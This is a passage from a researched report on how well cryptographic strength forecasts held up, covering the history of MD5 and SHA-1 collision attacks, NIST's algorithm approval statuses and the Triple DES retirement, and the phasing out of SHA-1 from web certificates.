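Lenstra and Verheul already knew about the first three breaks when they published their method, so only the last, the later distributed.net search that Schneier reported, tests their forecast. By the time of that break, their table required 72 bits, which would have made the search 256 times longer. The forecast passed this test, but volunteers with spare computer time are a weak substitute for the attackers that the recommended key lengths were meant to stop.

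Public breaks also come later than secret ones. In 1993 Michael Wiener, who later co-wrote the 1996 report, presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Lenstra and Verheul recount that someone then offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 15 percent less.

#### Errors about hardware

DES has the longest record of hardware estimates. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a $20 million machine that would find a key in 12 hours. Diffie corrected the figures in 1980 to $50 million and two days, which raised the estimated cost per key tenfold. At the Lenstra–Verheul growth rates, the 1980 figures imply that a $1 million machine would take six hours in 1993, which is close to Wiener's 3.5 hours.

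The prediction for 1998 was much further off. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a working machine. According to Lenstra and Verheul, it cost $130,000 and took 112 hours on average to find a key. Their growth rates predict 4.6 hours at that price, and the prices in the 1996 report imply about seven hours, even with chips from 1995.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher explained to Lenstra and Verheul that the project was so small that each doubling of its budget would have quadrupled the machine's speed. Both forecasts had assumed that speed rises in proportion to spending. The error was a factor of 24, but that is less than five bits of key, or about six years in the table. The error was also on the safe side, because the real attacker was weaker than the forecast.

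#### Errors about mathematics

Early estimates of the computing effort needed for factoring tended to be too high, which is dangerous because it makes keys look safer than they are. In the 1997 mailing-list thread *Comparing Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Peter Trei estimated that factoring a 512-bit number would take about 28,000 Mips years. Two years later, it took less than 10,000. Lenstra and Verheul mention another set of estimates, published at about the time of the factoring, that was 100 times too high.

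Lenstra and Verheul's forecast seems to have been too cautious. In 1999 NIST was planning a new version of its signature standard, in which each key has a long part, exposed to attacks similar to factoring, and a short part that is not. The planned pairs of lengths, in bits, were 1,024 with 160, 3,072 with 256, 7,680 with 384 and 15,360 with 512. Lenstra and Verheul objected that the long parts would have to grow much faster if attacks kept improving at the same rate. The 2025 draft by Barker and Barker lists the same pairs.

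By the Lenstra–Verheul conversion, a 3,072-bit RSA key had about 125 bits of strength in 1999. If new methods had halved the work of breaking it every 18 months, as the forecast assumed, it would have lost 18 bits by 2026, leaving about 107. Barker and Barker still rate it at 128, although they acknowledge advances in factoring. Lenstra's later update also recommends shorter RSA keys for 2026 than the original table did. The rating and the update both suggest that published factoring methods have improved more slowly than forecast, but a rating in a standard is an expert judgement and doesn't show what an intelligence agency may have found.

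Lenstra and Verheul's worst forecast was for hash functions, where they predicted no mathematical progress. Their table accepts a 160-bit function such as SHA-1, with 80 bits of strength against collisions, until 2013. Attacks in 2005 reduced this to 63 bits, when the table required 74 for that year.

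## How attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 went from theory to forgery

Lenstra and Verheul left mathematical progress out of their forecast. The longest record of that progress is in attacks on two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, four years before SHA-1. It produces 128-bit hashes, and software makers used it widely for over a decade. Researchers found weaknesses in both functions years before anyone used them to forge a signature.

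### Collisions and preimages

Attackers can try to solve several problems involving a hash function. The last column of the table gives the brute-force work for each problem when the hash values are n bits long.

| Problem | Starting point | What the attacker must find | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | A hash value | A message with that value | 2^n |
| Second preimage | A message | A different message with the same value | 2^n |
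| Collision | None | Any two messages with the same value | 2^(n/2) |
| Chosen-prefix collision | Two different beginnings of the attacker's choice | Continuations that give both messages the same value | 2^(n/2) |

Cryptographers call 2^(n/2) the birthday bound, because the same arithmetic makes it likely that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday. For MD5 the bound is 2^64 attempts, while a preimage takes 2^128.

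The difference between collision and preimage attacks matters for certificates. A website's certificate states that a certain public key belongs to that site, and a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate's hash value. An attacker who can find collisions can get the CA to sign a harmless certificate, then move the signature to a harmful one with the same hash value. A preimage attack would be more powerful, because the attacker could start from a certificate that the CA had already signed for someone else. But nobody has a practical preimage attack on MD5 or SHA-1, so forgers depend on collisions and need a CA to sign something they have written themselves.

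MD5 and SHA-1 process a message in blocks of 512 bits. They start from a fixed internal state, and a step called the compression function mixes each block into it. The state after the last block is the hash value. If two messages reach the same state at any point, adding the same text to both keeps their hash values equal, so an attacker has to produce a match only once.

### MD5 from first weakness to rogue certificate

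Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, trace the earliest attacks on MD5 to den Boer and Bosselaers in 1993 and Dobbertin a few years later. These attacks produced collisions in MD5's compression function, starting from states that the researchers could choose. The full MD5 algorithm has a fixed starting state, so the attacks could not produce two colliding files, and the software industry kept using MD5.

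In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang presented MD5 collisions, six months before she announced an attack on SHA-1. MD5CRK, a project that had been looking for a collision by brute force, ended its search. Wang's method had a serious limitation for forgers, because the two files had to be identical except for a short stretch of random-looking data. In 2005 she, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger hid this data in the public keys of two certificates, where it attracts no attention because keys look random anyway. Both certificates still had to name the same owner, so they were of little use for fraud.

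Marc Stevens removed this limitation in 2007 with a chosen-prefix attack, described in his master's thesis. Two certificates with the same MD5 hash could now carry different names. The attacker still had to predict everything the CA would write before the public key, including the serial number and the exact second the certificate became valid.

Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues did this with a commercial CA and described the attack in *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008). They collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web. About 30,000 came from CAs that Firefox trusted, and about 9,000 of those used MD5. Six CAs had issued MD5 certificates in 2008, and one, RapidSSL, accounted for 97 percent of the 9,000. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the buyer's final click.

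The team worked at weekends, when RapidSSL had fewer customers:

1. On Thursday night they bought a certificate to learn the current serial number, and picked a number about 1,000 higher for Sunday night. RapidSSL normally issued 800 to 1,000 certificates in that time.
2. Over the weekend they computed a pair of colliding certificates containing the predicted number and time. One attempt took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles, and up to 10 more on an ordinary computer.
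3. On Sunday they bought certificates until the counter was one short of the target, and sent the prepared request at the chosen second.

Three weekends failed because of timing, sometimes because another customer's order arrived first. The fourth succeeded, after the team had spent $657 on certificates.

The harmless certificate was for a website, but its rogue twin was for a CA, so the twin's owner could sign certificates for any website and all common browsers would accept them. Sites that had never used MD5 were equally exposed. The researchers dated the rogue certificate to August 2004 so browsers would reject it as expired, and they kept its private key secret. Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates within a day of the announcement.

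Random serial numbers would have prevented the attack even with MD5, because the attacker could not have computed the collision in advance. One of the other five CAs, TC TrustCenter, already used them. Sotirov and colleagues called such measures "mere band-aids", but the case shows that attackers may be able to exploit an algorithm's weakness at one organisation but not at another.

### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Once inside a local network, it intercepted other machines' requests to Windows Update, Microsoft's service for software patches, and sent those machines a fake patch that appeared to carry Microsoft's signature.

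Fillinger and Stevens explain that Microsoft had worked since at least 2008 to move its new signatures away from MD5 but had overlooked a licensing service. Flame's makers got this service to sign an innocent-looking certificate with the same MD5 hash as one that let them sign software. Windows also still accepted MD5 signatures so that old ones would keep working. Versions of Windows before Vista were vulnerable even without a collision, according to Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012). Cryptography Engineering's *Flame, certificates, collisions. Oh my* (2012) notes that the forgery may have been the first real use of an MD5 certificate collision.

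Only one of the two certificates has been found. Stevens had written a program that takes a single file, guesses the differences that a collision attack would have introduced, and checks whether the resulting pair collides. The program reconstructed the colliding part of the missing certificate and revealed a chosen-prefix attack unlike any published one. In 2012, CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, quoted him as saying that designing the attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

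He was less admiring in a later analysis with Fillinger. They estimated the work at about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core, while the best published method needed about 2^44.6. They found signs of considerable expertise but not of superior techniques. Flame's makers seem to have needed only a method that worked. Security companies attributed Flame to one or more governments, and *The Washington Post* cited unnamed officials who called it a joint American and Israeli operation. Kaspersky, one of those companies, estimated that Flame had been active since at least 2010, so it had probably run for at least two years before its discovery.

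### The falling cost of SHA-1 collisions

Attacks on SHA-1 advanced more slowly. The table omits unconfirmed claims. GPUs (graphics processors) are well suited to this kind of computation.

| Year | Result | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Collision by brute force, as designed | 2^80 | |
| 2005 | Collision, on paper | 2^69 | |
| 2013 | Collision, on paper | 2^61 | |
| 2015 | Collision in the compression function only, carried out | 2^57.5 | 10 days on 64 GPUs |
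| 2017 | Collision, carried out | 2^63.1 | $110,000 to $560,000 |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, carried out | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |
| 2020 | Collision, improved method | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |

Between 2005 and 2013 there were also false alarms. In *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, Schneier reported a new attack that needed 2^52 operations and wrote that an actual collision should follow within the year if the attack was correct. None did, and the best attack in 2013 still took 2^61 operations. Researchers in Graz, Austria, began searching for a collision on volunteers' computers in 2007 and had covered less than a tenth of the search space by the end of 2008.

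CWI and Google announced the first public SHA-1 collision in 2017 and named it SHAttered. *The first collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, presents two PDFs that display different content but have the same SHA-1 value. The computation took about 6,500 years of CPU time and 100 years of GPU time, spread over several data centres. The dollar figures in the table cover only the second, more expensive of its two stages. The lower figure assumes the attacker waits for cheap spare capacity on Amazon's rental service.

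The computation took about four times as much work as the 2013 paper had estimated. GPUs are less efficient at the attack than at ordinary hashing, and running it across data centres wasted some computation. The amount of work also depends a good deal on luck. Stevens and colleagues needed only two-fifths of the expected number of partial solutions, and they estimate that the same method could have taken from 2^62.3 to 2^65.1 operations.

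SHAttered was an ordinary collision, so both files had to begin in the same way. Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* carried out a chosen-prefix attack, which lets the two files begin differently. The attack ran for two months on 900 rented gaming GPUs and cost $75,000, partly because rental prices were higher at the time and some time was lost on preparation. Its target was PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which users confirm each other's identities by signing their keys. The attacker creates one key with his own name and picture and another with the victim's name, making the parts that other people sign have the same SHA-1 value. Anyone who checks the attacker's identity and signs the first key has unknowingly signed the second as well. The attacker can then sign documents in the victim's name.

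The work needed for the best chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 was estimated at 2^77.1 in 2013 and 2^67.1 in 2019. By 2020 it was 2^63.4, about 13,000 times less than in 2013. Hardware that doubles in speed every eighteen months would have become only 25 times faster over those seven years.

Combining the two functions adds little protection. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, used an MD5 value and a SHA-1 value side by side. An attacker can compute 64 SHA-1 collisions one after another, each offering a choice between two blocks. That gives 2^64 different messages with the same SHA-1 value, enough to expect that two of them also share an MD5 value. Leurent and Peyrin put the total at 2^67.2 operations, or about $720,000, compared with the birthday bound of 2^144 suggested by the combined length of 288 bits.

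### Jesse Walker's forecast

In October 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated when a SHA-1 collision would become affordable, and Schneier published the calculation in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker assumed an attack would take 2^60 SHA-1 operations at 2^14 processor cycles each, or 2^74 cycles. A server with 32 cores performed about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. At Amazon's price of about $350 per server-year, it would cost $2.77 million. He also assumed that rental prices would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every eighteen months, so the cost would fall by three-quarters every three years.

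The table compares Walker's forecast with later figures. Walker gave the amount for 2015, and the amounts for 2017 and 2020 come from applying his rule to years between the dates he used.

| Year | Walker's rule | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |

The 2015 estimate is a projection from *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015), based on the paper's attack on the compression function. When the paper came out, Schneier told Threatpost (*Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*) that the old forecast had allowed for Moore's law but not for improvements in the attack, which nobody can predict.

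Walker concluded that organised criminals would be able to afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021. Both dates were close. The first collision came in 2017, and in 2020 two academics paid for a chosen-prefix collision, which is harder to produce.

The calculation behind the dates was less accurate. A reader commented under Schneier's post that 2^14 cycles per operation looked far too high. The speed Stevens and colleagues measured in 2017 implies about 220 cycles, so Walker's figure was more than 70 times too high. Another reader objected that the server Amazon rented at that price had about a tenth of the computing power Walker described. The 2017 attack also needed over eight times as many operations as he assumed. Together, the last two errors would have made the forecast about 85 times too low, but the first nearly cancelled them out. Walker had invited readers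 to correct his model, and said that the uncertainties made the move away from SHA-1 more urgent.

### How much warning users had

| Event | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published weakness | 1993, in the compression function | 2005, in the full function |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| First demonstrated forgery of an identity | 2008 | 2020 |

By this count, users of both functions had 15 years between the first credible result and a demonstrated forgery. The intervals match partly by accident, because the count starts from different kinds of attack. The 1993 attack on MD5 covered only a component, and many users could reasonably have thought it harmless. The first published attack on the full function came with a working collision, so users who waited for a full attack had four years before the rogue certificate. The first published attack on the full SHA-1 function came 12 years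 before a collision and 15 before a forgery. Two functions are too few to establish a typical interval, especially as both belong to the same family and were broken by related methods.

The last stage can be short. Stevens and his co-authors published the chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in May 2007, and RapidSSL signed the team's certificate 18 months later. These intervals also cover only public research. Flame's makers had their own chosen-prefix method, and nobody else knows when they developed it.

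Many users kept SHA-1 for most of the time they had to replace it. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for new signatures after 2013, and the major browsers now reject SHA-1 certificates. But Leurent and Peyrin found in 2020 that about 17 percent of servers with SSH, a protocol for remote login, still used SHA-1 to sign the start of a connection. They blame the delay on the cost of replacement, the difficulty of exploiting an ordinary collision, and the more than ten years that passed before anyone computed one. Each year without a collision made the threat look more theoretical, which made the long warning less effective.

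### Failure property by property

MD5 no longer resists collisions at all. A smartphone can find one in 30 seconds, according to a chart by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, but finding a preimage remains impractical. Sotirov and colleagues therefore told the owners of websites with MD5 certificates that they didn't need to replace them. An attacker could copy a signature only from a certificate built for the purpose, not from an ordinary one. The danger came from certificate authorities that continued to sign new requests with MD5.

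HMAC is a way of using a hash function to check that a message comes from someone who knows a secret key. The sender hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the result with the key again. For a key K and message m, with two fixed constants a and b, the formula is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. To construct a collision, an attacker has to know the internal state before the colliding blocks, and here that state depends on the secret key. Schneier, in *SHA-1 Broken*, wrote in 2005 that the new attack was fatal for signatures but left HMAC unaffected. Fifteen years later Leurent and Peyrin still judged that their attack did not threaten it. About 2 percent of the connections that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, measured were using HMAC with SHA-1 at the time.

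Time limits can also protect a use that depends on collision resistance. When two computers open a TLS connection, they may sign a hash of the messages exchanged so far, and an attacker between them could use a chosen-prefix collision to tamper with those messages. The attacker would have to compute the collision before the connection times out, usually within seconds, while Leurent and Peyrin's computation took two months. They still advised removing SHA-1 from these signatures as soon as possible and avoiding it in HMAC where possible.

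## NIST's approval statuses and the retirement of DES and Triple DES

An attack can make an algorithm unsafe for one use but not another. The attacks on SHA-1, for example, made it unsafe for signatures but not for HMAC. NIST therefore gives each use its own approval status. It lists the statuses in Special Publication 800-131A, by Elaine Barker and Allen Roginsky, first published in January 2011. NIST revised the list in 2015 and 2019, and released a draft of a third revision in October 2024.

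### The four statuses

The 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky uses four terms:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Approved, as long as the user follows NIST's guidance for the algorithm |
| Deprecated | Still permitted, but at some risk, which the data owner must examine before deciding whether to go on |
| Disallowed | No longer permitted for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Permitted only for processing data that already has protection, such as decrypting an old file or checking an old signature |

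NIST's wording has become more cautious. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) defined "acceptable" to mean that an algorithm was safe to use and had no known security risk. The 2024 definition mentions only approval. The first two editions also had a "restricted" status for deprecated algorithms with extra conditions on their use, which NIST dropped in 2019.

A status applies to an algorithm, a key length and a purpose together. The 2024 draft disallows creating RSA signatures with keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Keys from 2,048 bits up to 3,072 are acceptable through 2030 and deprecated afterwards, and longer keys are acceptable with no end date for now. AES is acceptable at all three key lengths, but its status also depends on how it is applied. The draft disallows using it to protect secret data in ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of a message produce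 identical blocks of output. ECB remains acceptable for a few purposes other than keeping data secret.

SHA-1 shows how far the statuses of one algorithm can diverge:

| Use of SHA-1 | 2011 edition | 2019 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating signatures | Deprecated 2011–2013, then disallowed | Disallowed, with a few exceptions for specific protocols | Disallowed |
| Checking signatures | Legacy use from 2011 | Legacy use | Legacy use |
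| Creating other protection, such as HMAC values | Acceptable | Acceptable where collisions do no harm | Deprecated through 2030, then disallowed |
| Processing other protected data | Acceptable | Acceptable where collisions do no harm | Acceptable through 2030, then legacy use |

The ban on SHA-1 signatures took effect three years before anyone produced a collision. If the draft becomes final, NIST will also end the use of SHA-1 in HMAC, even though no published attack threatens that use.

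### Why old data has its own rules

If NIST banned every use of an algorithm at once, agencies could no longer read their own encrypted archives or check the signatures on old contracts. Banning new encryption reduces how much data an attacker can read later, but banning decryption would protect nothing, because an attacker with a copy of an encrypted file can break the encryption whether or not the owner ever opens the file.

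Under the 2024 draft, an algorithm that is acceptable or deprecated for creating protection is therefore acceptable for processing data already protected with it. Once NIST disallows the algorithm for new protection, processing becomes legacy use. Legacy use makes sense only if genuine old data exists. NIST had already raised its minimum strength to 112 bits when it approved KMAC, a newer alternative to HMAC, so nobody should have KMAC values made with weaker keys. The draft disallows both creating and checking such values.

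According to the draft, even when software is permitted to process old data, it should by default trust that data no more than unprotected data, and should clearly show users which data falls into this group. If attackers can break the old algorithm, they may have read or written the file.

Data encrypted with a weak algorithm may already have been exposed, so Barker and Roginsky recommend telling users that it may no longer be confidential and replacing any passwords or keys it contains. According to the 2011 edition, a file that has never left secure storage may still be confidential, and its owner can keep it so by encrypting it again with a stronger algorithm. If the file was ever sent over the internet, an attacker may already have a copy, which encrypting the owner's copy again would not protect.

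With signatures, the danger is that someone acts on a forgery. The date on a signature is little help, because a forger who can break the algorithm can backdate a signature to when NIST still approved it. The draft therefore advises that software treat an old signature as invalid even if it passes the check, or at least display a warning. It allows an exception when other evidence, such as a well-protected log file, shows that the signature existed before the algorithm lost its approval. Trust in the signature then depends on how well the log is protected.

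### From DES to Triple DES

NIST withdrew the DES standard in 2005, seven years after the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine to find DES keys. This was before the first edition of the status list, so DES never passed through the four statuses, though its successor, Triple DES, did.

Triple DES runs DES three times on each block, using two or three different 56-bit keys. The three-key version has 168 key bits, but NIST rates it at 112 bits of strength because a meet-in-the-middle attack takes about 2^112 operations.

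The strength of two-key Triple DES depends on how much data the attacker has. Barker and Roginsky give it as 120 − n bits, where the attacker knows 2^n message blocks and their encrypted forms, all under the same key. With 2^40 such blocks, or about 9 terabytes, the strength is 80 bits. NIST wanted to end the use of 80-bit algorithms, but it let agencies keep two-key Triple DES through 2015 if they encrypted no more than 2^20 blocks under any one key. Under that limit, n could not exceed 20, so the strength was at least 100 bits.

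#### Sweet32

The three-key version had a different weakness, which a longer key would not have fixed. Like DES, it encrypts data in blocks of only 64 bits. By the birthday bound, two encrypted blocks are likely to match once someone has encrypted about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes) under one key.

A match reveals something about the message. In a common way of using block ciphers, the sender combines each message block m with the previous encrypted block c before encrypting it:

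cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

If two encrypted blocks cᵢ and cⱼ are equal, their inputs must have been equal too, which gives

mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁.

The attacker has seen both values on the right, so if they know one of the two message blocks, they can calculate the other without finding the key. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent turned this old observation into a practical attack called Sweet32. They made a browser send the same login cookie repeatedly in one long encrypted session, until a block of the cookie matched a block whose content they knew.

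In November 2017, NIST limited three-key Triple DES to 2^20 blocks per key, or about 8 megabytes. That many encrypted blocks form about 2^39 pairs, each with a one in 2^64 chance of matching, so the chance of any match under one key is about one in 34 million. The limit makes attacks that rely on matching blocks impractical, but it also makes Triple DES awkward for anything that sends much data. AES has 128-bit blocks, so a match becomes reasonably likely only after about 300 million terabytes under one key.

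| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | DES becomes the federal standard |
| 2005 | NIST withdraws DES |
| January 2011 | Two-key Triple DES becomes restricted to 2^20 blocks per key; the three-key version is acceptable |
| End of 2015 | Last day for encrypting with two-key Triple DES |
| 2016 | Sweet32 |
| November 2017 | NIST limits the three-key version to 2^20 blocks per key |
| March 2019 | The three-key version becomes deprecated, and new applications may no longer use it for encryption |
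| End of 2023 | Last day for encrypting with three-key Triple DES; decryption remains as legacy use |

In November 2015, *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) still listed three-key Triple DES as acceptable, with no end date. The algorithm was disallowed just over eight years later. The 2019 edition (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) banned new applications at once, which kept the deprecated period from attracting new users, and gave existing applications almost five years to change.

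Three-key Triple DES has a 112-bit security rating. NIST planned to accept other algorithms of that strength until the end of 2030, seven years after its deadline for retiring Triple DES. The rating measures the work needed to find the key and does not account for block size, so anyone who relied on it alone would have kept using the cipher too long.

### How the dates slip

In 2005 NIST announced that federal agencies should raise their minimum cryptographic strength from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. Academic research at the time suggested that 1,024-bit RSA keys, which have about 80 bits of strength, would be broken or in serious danger by then. In January 2011, after the deadline had passed, NIST extended it to the end of 2013 for signatures and several key-exchange methods.

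Barker and Roginsky explain that factoring had progressed more slowly than expected. In December 2009, a team reported the first factoring of a 768-bit RSA number, after six months of computation, and estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be a thousand times harder. NIST concluded that nobody was likely to factor a 1,024-bit number for another six or seven years.

This is a cautious estimate. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take seven years at the combined rates that Lenstra and Verheul assumed for hardware, attackers' budgets and factoring methods. If only hardware improved, doubling every 18 months, they would take 15 years. NIST granted the extension because factoring had progressed more slowly than forecast, but it still assumed rapid progress from then on and set the new deadline at least two years before the expected break.

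NIST's other reason was that some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit keys. This showed only that the people who maintained those protocols had not finished updating them in time, not that the keys were strong enough. NIST classified use of the keys during the extra three years as deprecated, which meant that agencies could keep using them, but NIST did not promise they were safe, and each data owner had to decide whether to accept the risk.

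The argument about factoring doesn't apply to SHA-1, which received the same extension. The 2011 edition acknowledged that researchers had reported attacks on SHA-1, but still counted it as having 80 bits of strength for signatures "for the purpose of discussion". Six years earlier, Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had estimated that finding a collision would take 2^69 operations, so the schedule rested on a strength figure that was already out of date. NIST did warn that attackers would quite likely produce collisions in the foreseeable future, and advised against using SHA-1 to sign certificates, where the risk was highest. No public collision appeared before the 2013 deadline, so the extension did no known harm.

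Other deadlines moved as well:

| Practice to end | Earlier deadline | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures with 80 bits of strength | End of 2010 | End of 2013 |
| Encryption with two-key Triple DES | End of 2010 | End of 2015, with a data limit |
| Key-agreement methods that depart from NIST's specifications | End of 2017 | End of 2020 |
| Sending keys under RSA with an old padding method (PKCS #1 v1.5) | End of 2017 | End of 2023 |

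The 2011 edition set no end date for the last two practices if the keys were long enough. In 2015, Barker and Roginsky set a deadline of 2017, which the 2019 edition replaced almost 15 months after it had passed. A company that met the 2017 deadline therefore paid for the change up to six years before its slower competitors had to.

NIST kept to its schedule for three-key Triple DES. The 2019 edition set the end of 2023 as the deadline, and the 2024 draft lists the cipher as disallowed. NIST probably kept to the schedule because a replacement was ready. AES had been a federal standard since 2001, 22 years before the deadline. By contrast, supporters of 1,024-bit RSA keys could point to protocols that accepted nothing else.

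### The 2024 draft

The third revision would raise the minimum strength again, from 112 bits to 128, but the rules would differ by algorithm. Ciphers and hash functions would have to meet the new minimum from 1 January 2031. That would rule out hash functions with 224-bit outputs, because finding a collision takes only about 2^112 attempts. For new protection, these functions and all remaining uses of SHA-1 would be deprecated through 2030 and disallowed afterwards. NIST asked reviewers whether the date would be too great a burden for users of the 224-bit functions, so it may still change.

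NIST had planned the same step to 128 bits for RSA and elliptic-curve schemes. The draft proposes to deprecate the 112-bit versions after 2030 instead of banning them. A large quantum computer would break both kinds of scheme at any key length, so users who moved to longer keys in 2031 would soon have to change again. NIST would rather they move once, directly to quantum-resistant algorithms.

The drawback is that 2,048-bit RSA keys would stay in use longer than planned. Barker and Roginsky judge that the 112-bit versions don't appear to be in imminent danger, but reserve the right to require 128 bits if attacks become viable. They also recommend that prudent users consider moving to 128 bits on the original schedule. In 2031, an agency that follows this advice could therefore have different keys from one that only meets the deadline.

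The draft had apparently still not become final two years after its release. NIST's page for Barker and Roginsky listed the 2019 edition as the final version in March 2026, and no final third revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2019 rules therefore remain in force, and they list SHA-1 as acceptable for HMAC with no end date. NIST had said it would adjust the list to its timetable for quantum-resistant algorithms, which may explain the delay. It finished that timetable, IR 8547, only in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

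Makers of hardware that takes years to design can't wait for the final text. NIST encourages agencies to use its drafts for planning, but current requirements stay in effect until a new document is complete. Anyone preparing to drop SHA-1 or the 224-bit hash functions by the end of 2030 is working towards a date that NIST has proposed but not yet adopted, and might move as it has moved others. The date is already final for RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, because the final version of IR 8547 deprecates quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030, according to Help Net Security.

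### Who has to follow the list

The list applies to US federal agencies when they protect sensitive but unclassified information. It covers national security systems only if the officials responsible for them agree. Companies and other governments may follow it voluntarily.

Agencies can be stricter than the list but not more lenient. An agency that decides a deprecated algorithm is too risky for a particular application must treat it as disallowed there, but it cannot choose to accept an algorithm that NIST has disallowed. NIST therefore judges new attacks, while the agencies, which know what their data is worth, decide within limits how much risk to tolerate.

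Enforcement works mainly through product testing. The FIPS 140 standard sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts, signs and hashes data. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run a programme that validates these modules, and a related programme checks whether a product carries out each algorithm correctly. Agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. According to Barker and Roginsky, testing against the status list takes place within these two programmes.

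A company that wants federal customers therefore has to offer algorithms that NIST still approves. The requirement also affects organizations outside NIST's authority, such as banks and hospitals, because companies often sell them the same validated products they built for the government. NIST can also change what federal agencies run without inspecting every agency's computers.

Testing covers only part of what the list requires. The 2011 edition acknowledges that some requirements may fall outside the two programmes, and leaves those to whoever builds, installs or configures the software. A laboratory can confirm that a module computes AES correctly, but not whether an agency will re-encrypt its old archive or whether an email program will warn readers that a message's signature dates from when SHA-1 was in use.

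## Removing SHA-1 from web certificates

NIST can tell federal agencies which algorithms to use, but it has no such power over the web. Website owners buy their certificates from certificate authorities (CAs), and browser makers decide which CAs to trust. Getting all of them to give up SHA-1 took six years, from the first industry advice in 2011 until browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates in 2017.

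### How browsers, CAs and websites depend on one another

A browser relies on a list of root certificates from certificate authorities (CAs) that the maker of the browser or operating system has approved. A CA uses its root to sign certificates for subordinate CAs, which sign the certificates of websites. When someone opens a site, the browser checks the signatures in this chain up to the root. It trusts the root because the root is on the list, so a SHA-1 signature on a root certificate does no harm, as Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) explains.

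Any trusted CA can normally sign a certificate for any website, so the rogue CA certificate of 2008 endangered even sites that had never used MD5. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) warned that sites that switched away from SHA-1 would remain at risk as long as browsers accepted it. A bank that replaced its SHA-1 certificate got little protection until CAs stopped signing with SHA-1 and browsers stopped accepting it.

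Website owners and browser makers both had reasons to delay dropping SHA-1. Website owners wanted certificates that worked for all their visitors, including those with old software. If a browser maker had rejected SHA-1 before its rivals did, its users would have lost access to sites that still opened in other browsers, and users tend to blame the browser when a site fails.

In an August 2014 proposal to developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Chrome engineer Ryan Sleevi wrote that a CA that refused orders for SHA-1 certificates would lose those customers to a competitor. This is a collective-action problem, because everyone would be safer if all CAs stopped, but the first to stop would lose business. Sleevi concluded that CAs would keep selling SHA-1 certificates for as long as browsers supported them. Chrome had dropped MD5 only in December 2011, three years after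 researchers obtained a rogue certificate, and even then the change broke security products in many companies.

### Advice without a date, then dates without a penalty

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers that sets minimum rules for certificates. To pass, a rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and more than half of those cast by browser makers. The Forum's Baseline Requirements of 2011 allowed SHA-1 until browsers used by "a substantial portion of relying-parties worldwide" supported SHA-256, but did not set a date or define a substantial portion. Two years later, SHA-1 accounted for over 98 percent of certificates issued worldwide, according to a Microsoft policy forwarded to a mailing list (West, 2013, *Microsoft, RC4 and SHA-1*).

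That policy, announced in November 2013, set the first firm dates. CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites by 1 January 2016, and Windows would stop accepting them a year later. Microsoft could impose this alone, because few customers would buy certificates that Windows did not trust. Judging by the attack estimates in Microsoft's *Security advisory 2880823 recommendation to discontinue use of SHA 1* (Peteroy, 2013), the company acted before forgery was practical.

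Microsoft also promised to review the policy in mid-2015. InfoQ (2013) reported that the review would consider whether SHA-1 still resisted preimage attacks and whether too many devices were unable to switch. Some CAs took this as a sign that Microsoft might move the deadline. At a Forum meeting in February 2014, one CA's representative argued for continuing to sell three-year SHA-1 certificates because Microsoft could still extend it. Microsoft's Tom Albertson replied that the date would most likely not change. Another participant said the industry usually had a "double sunset", a stated deadline followed by a reprieve once customers complained.

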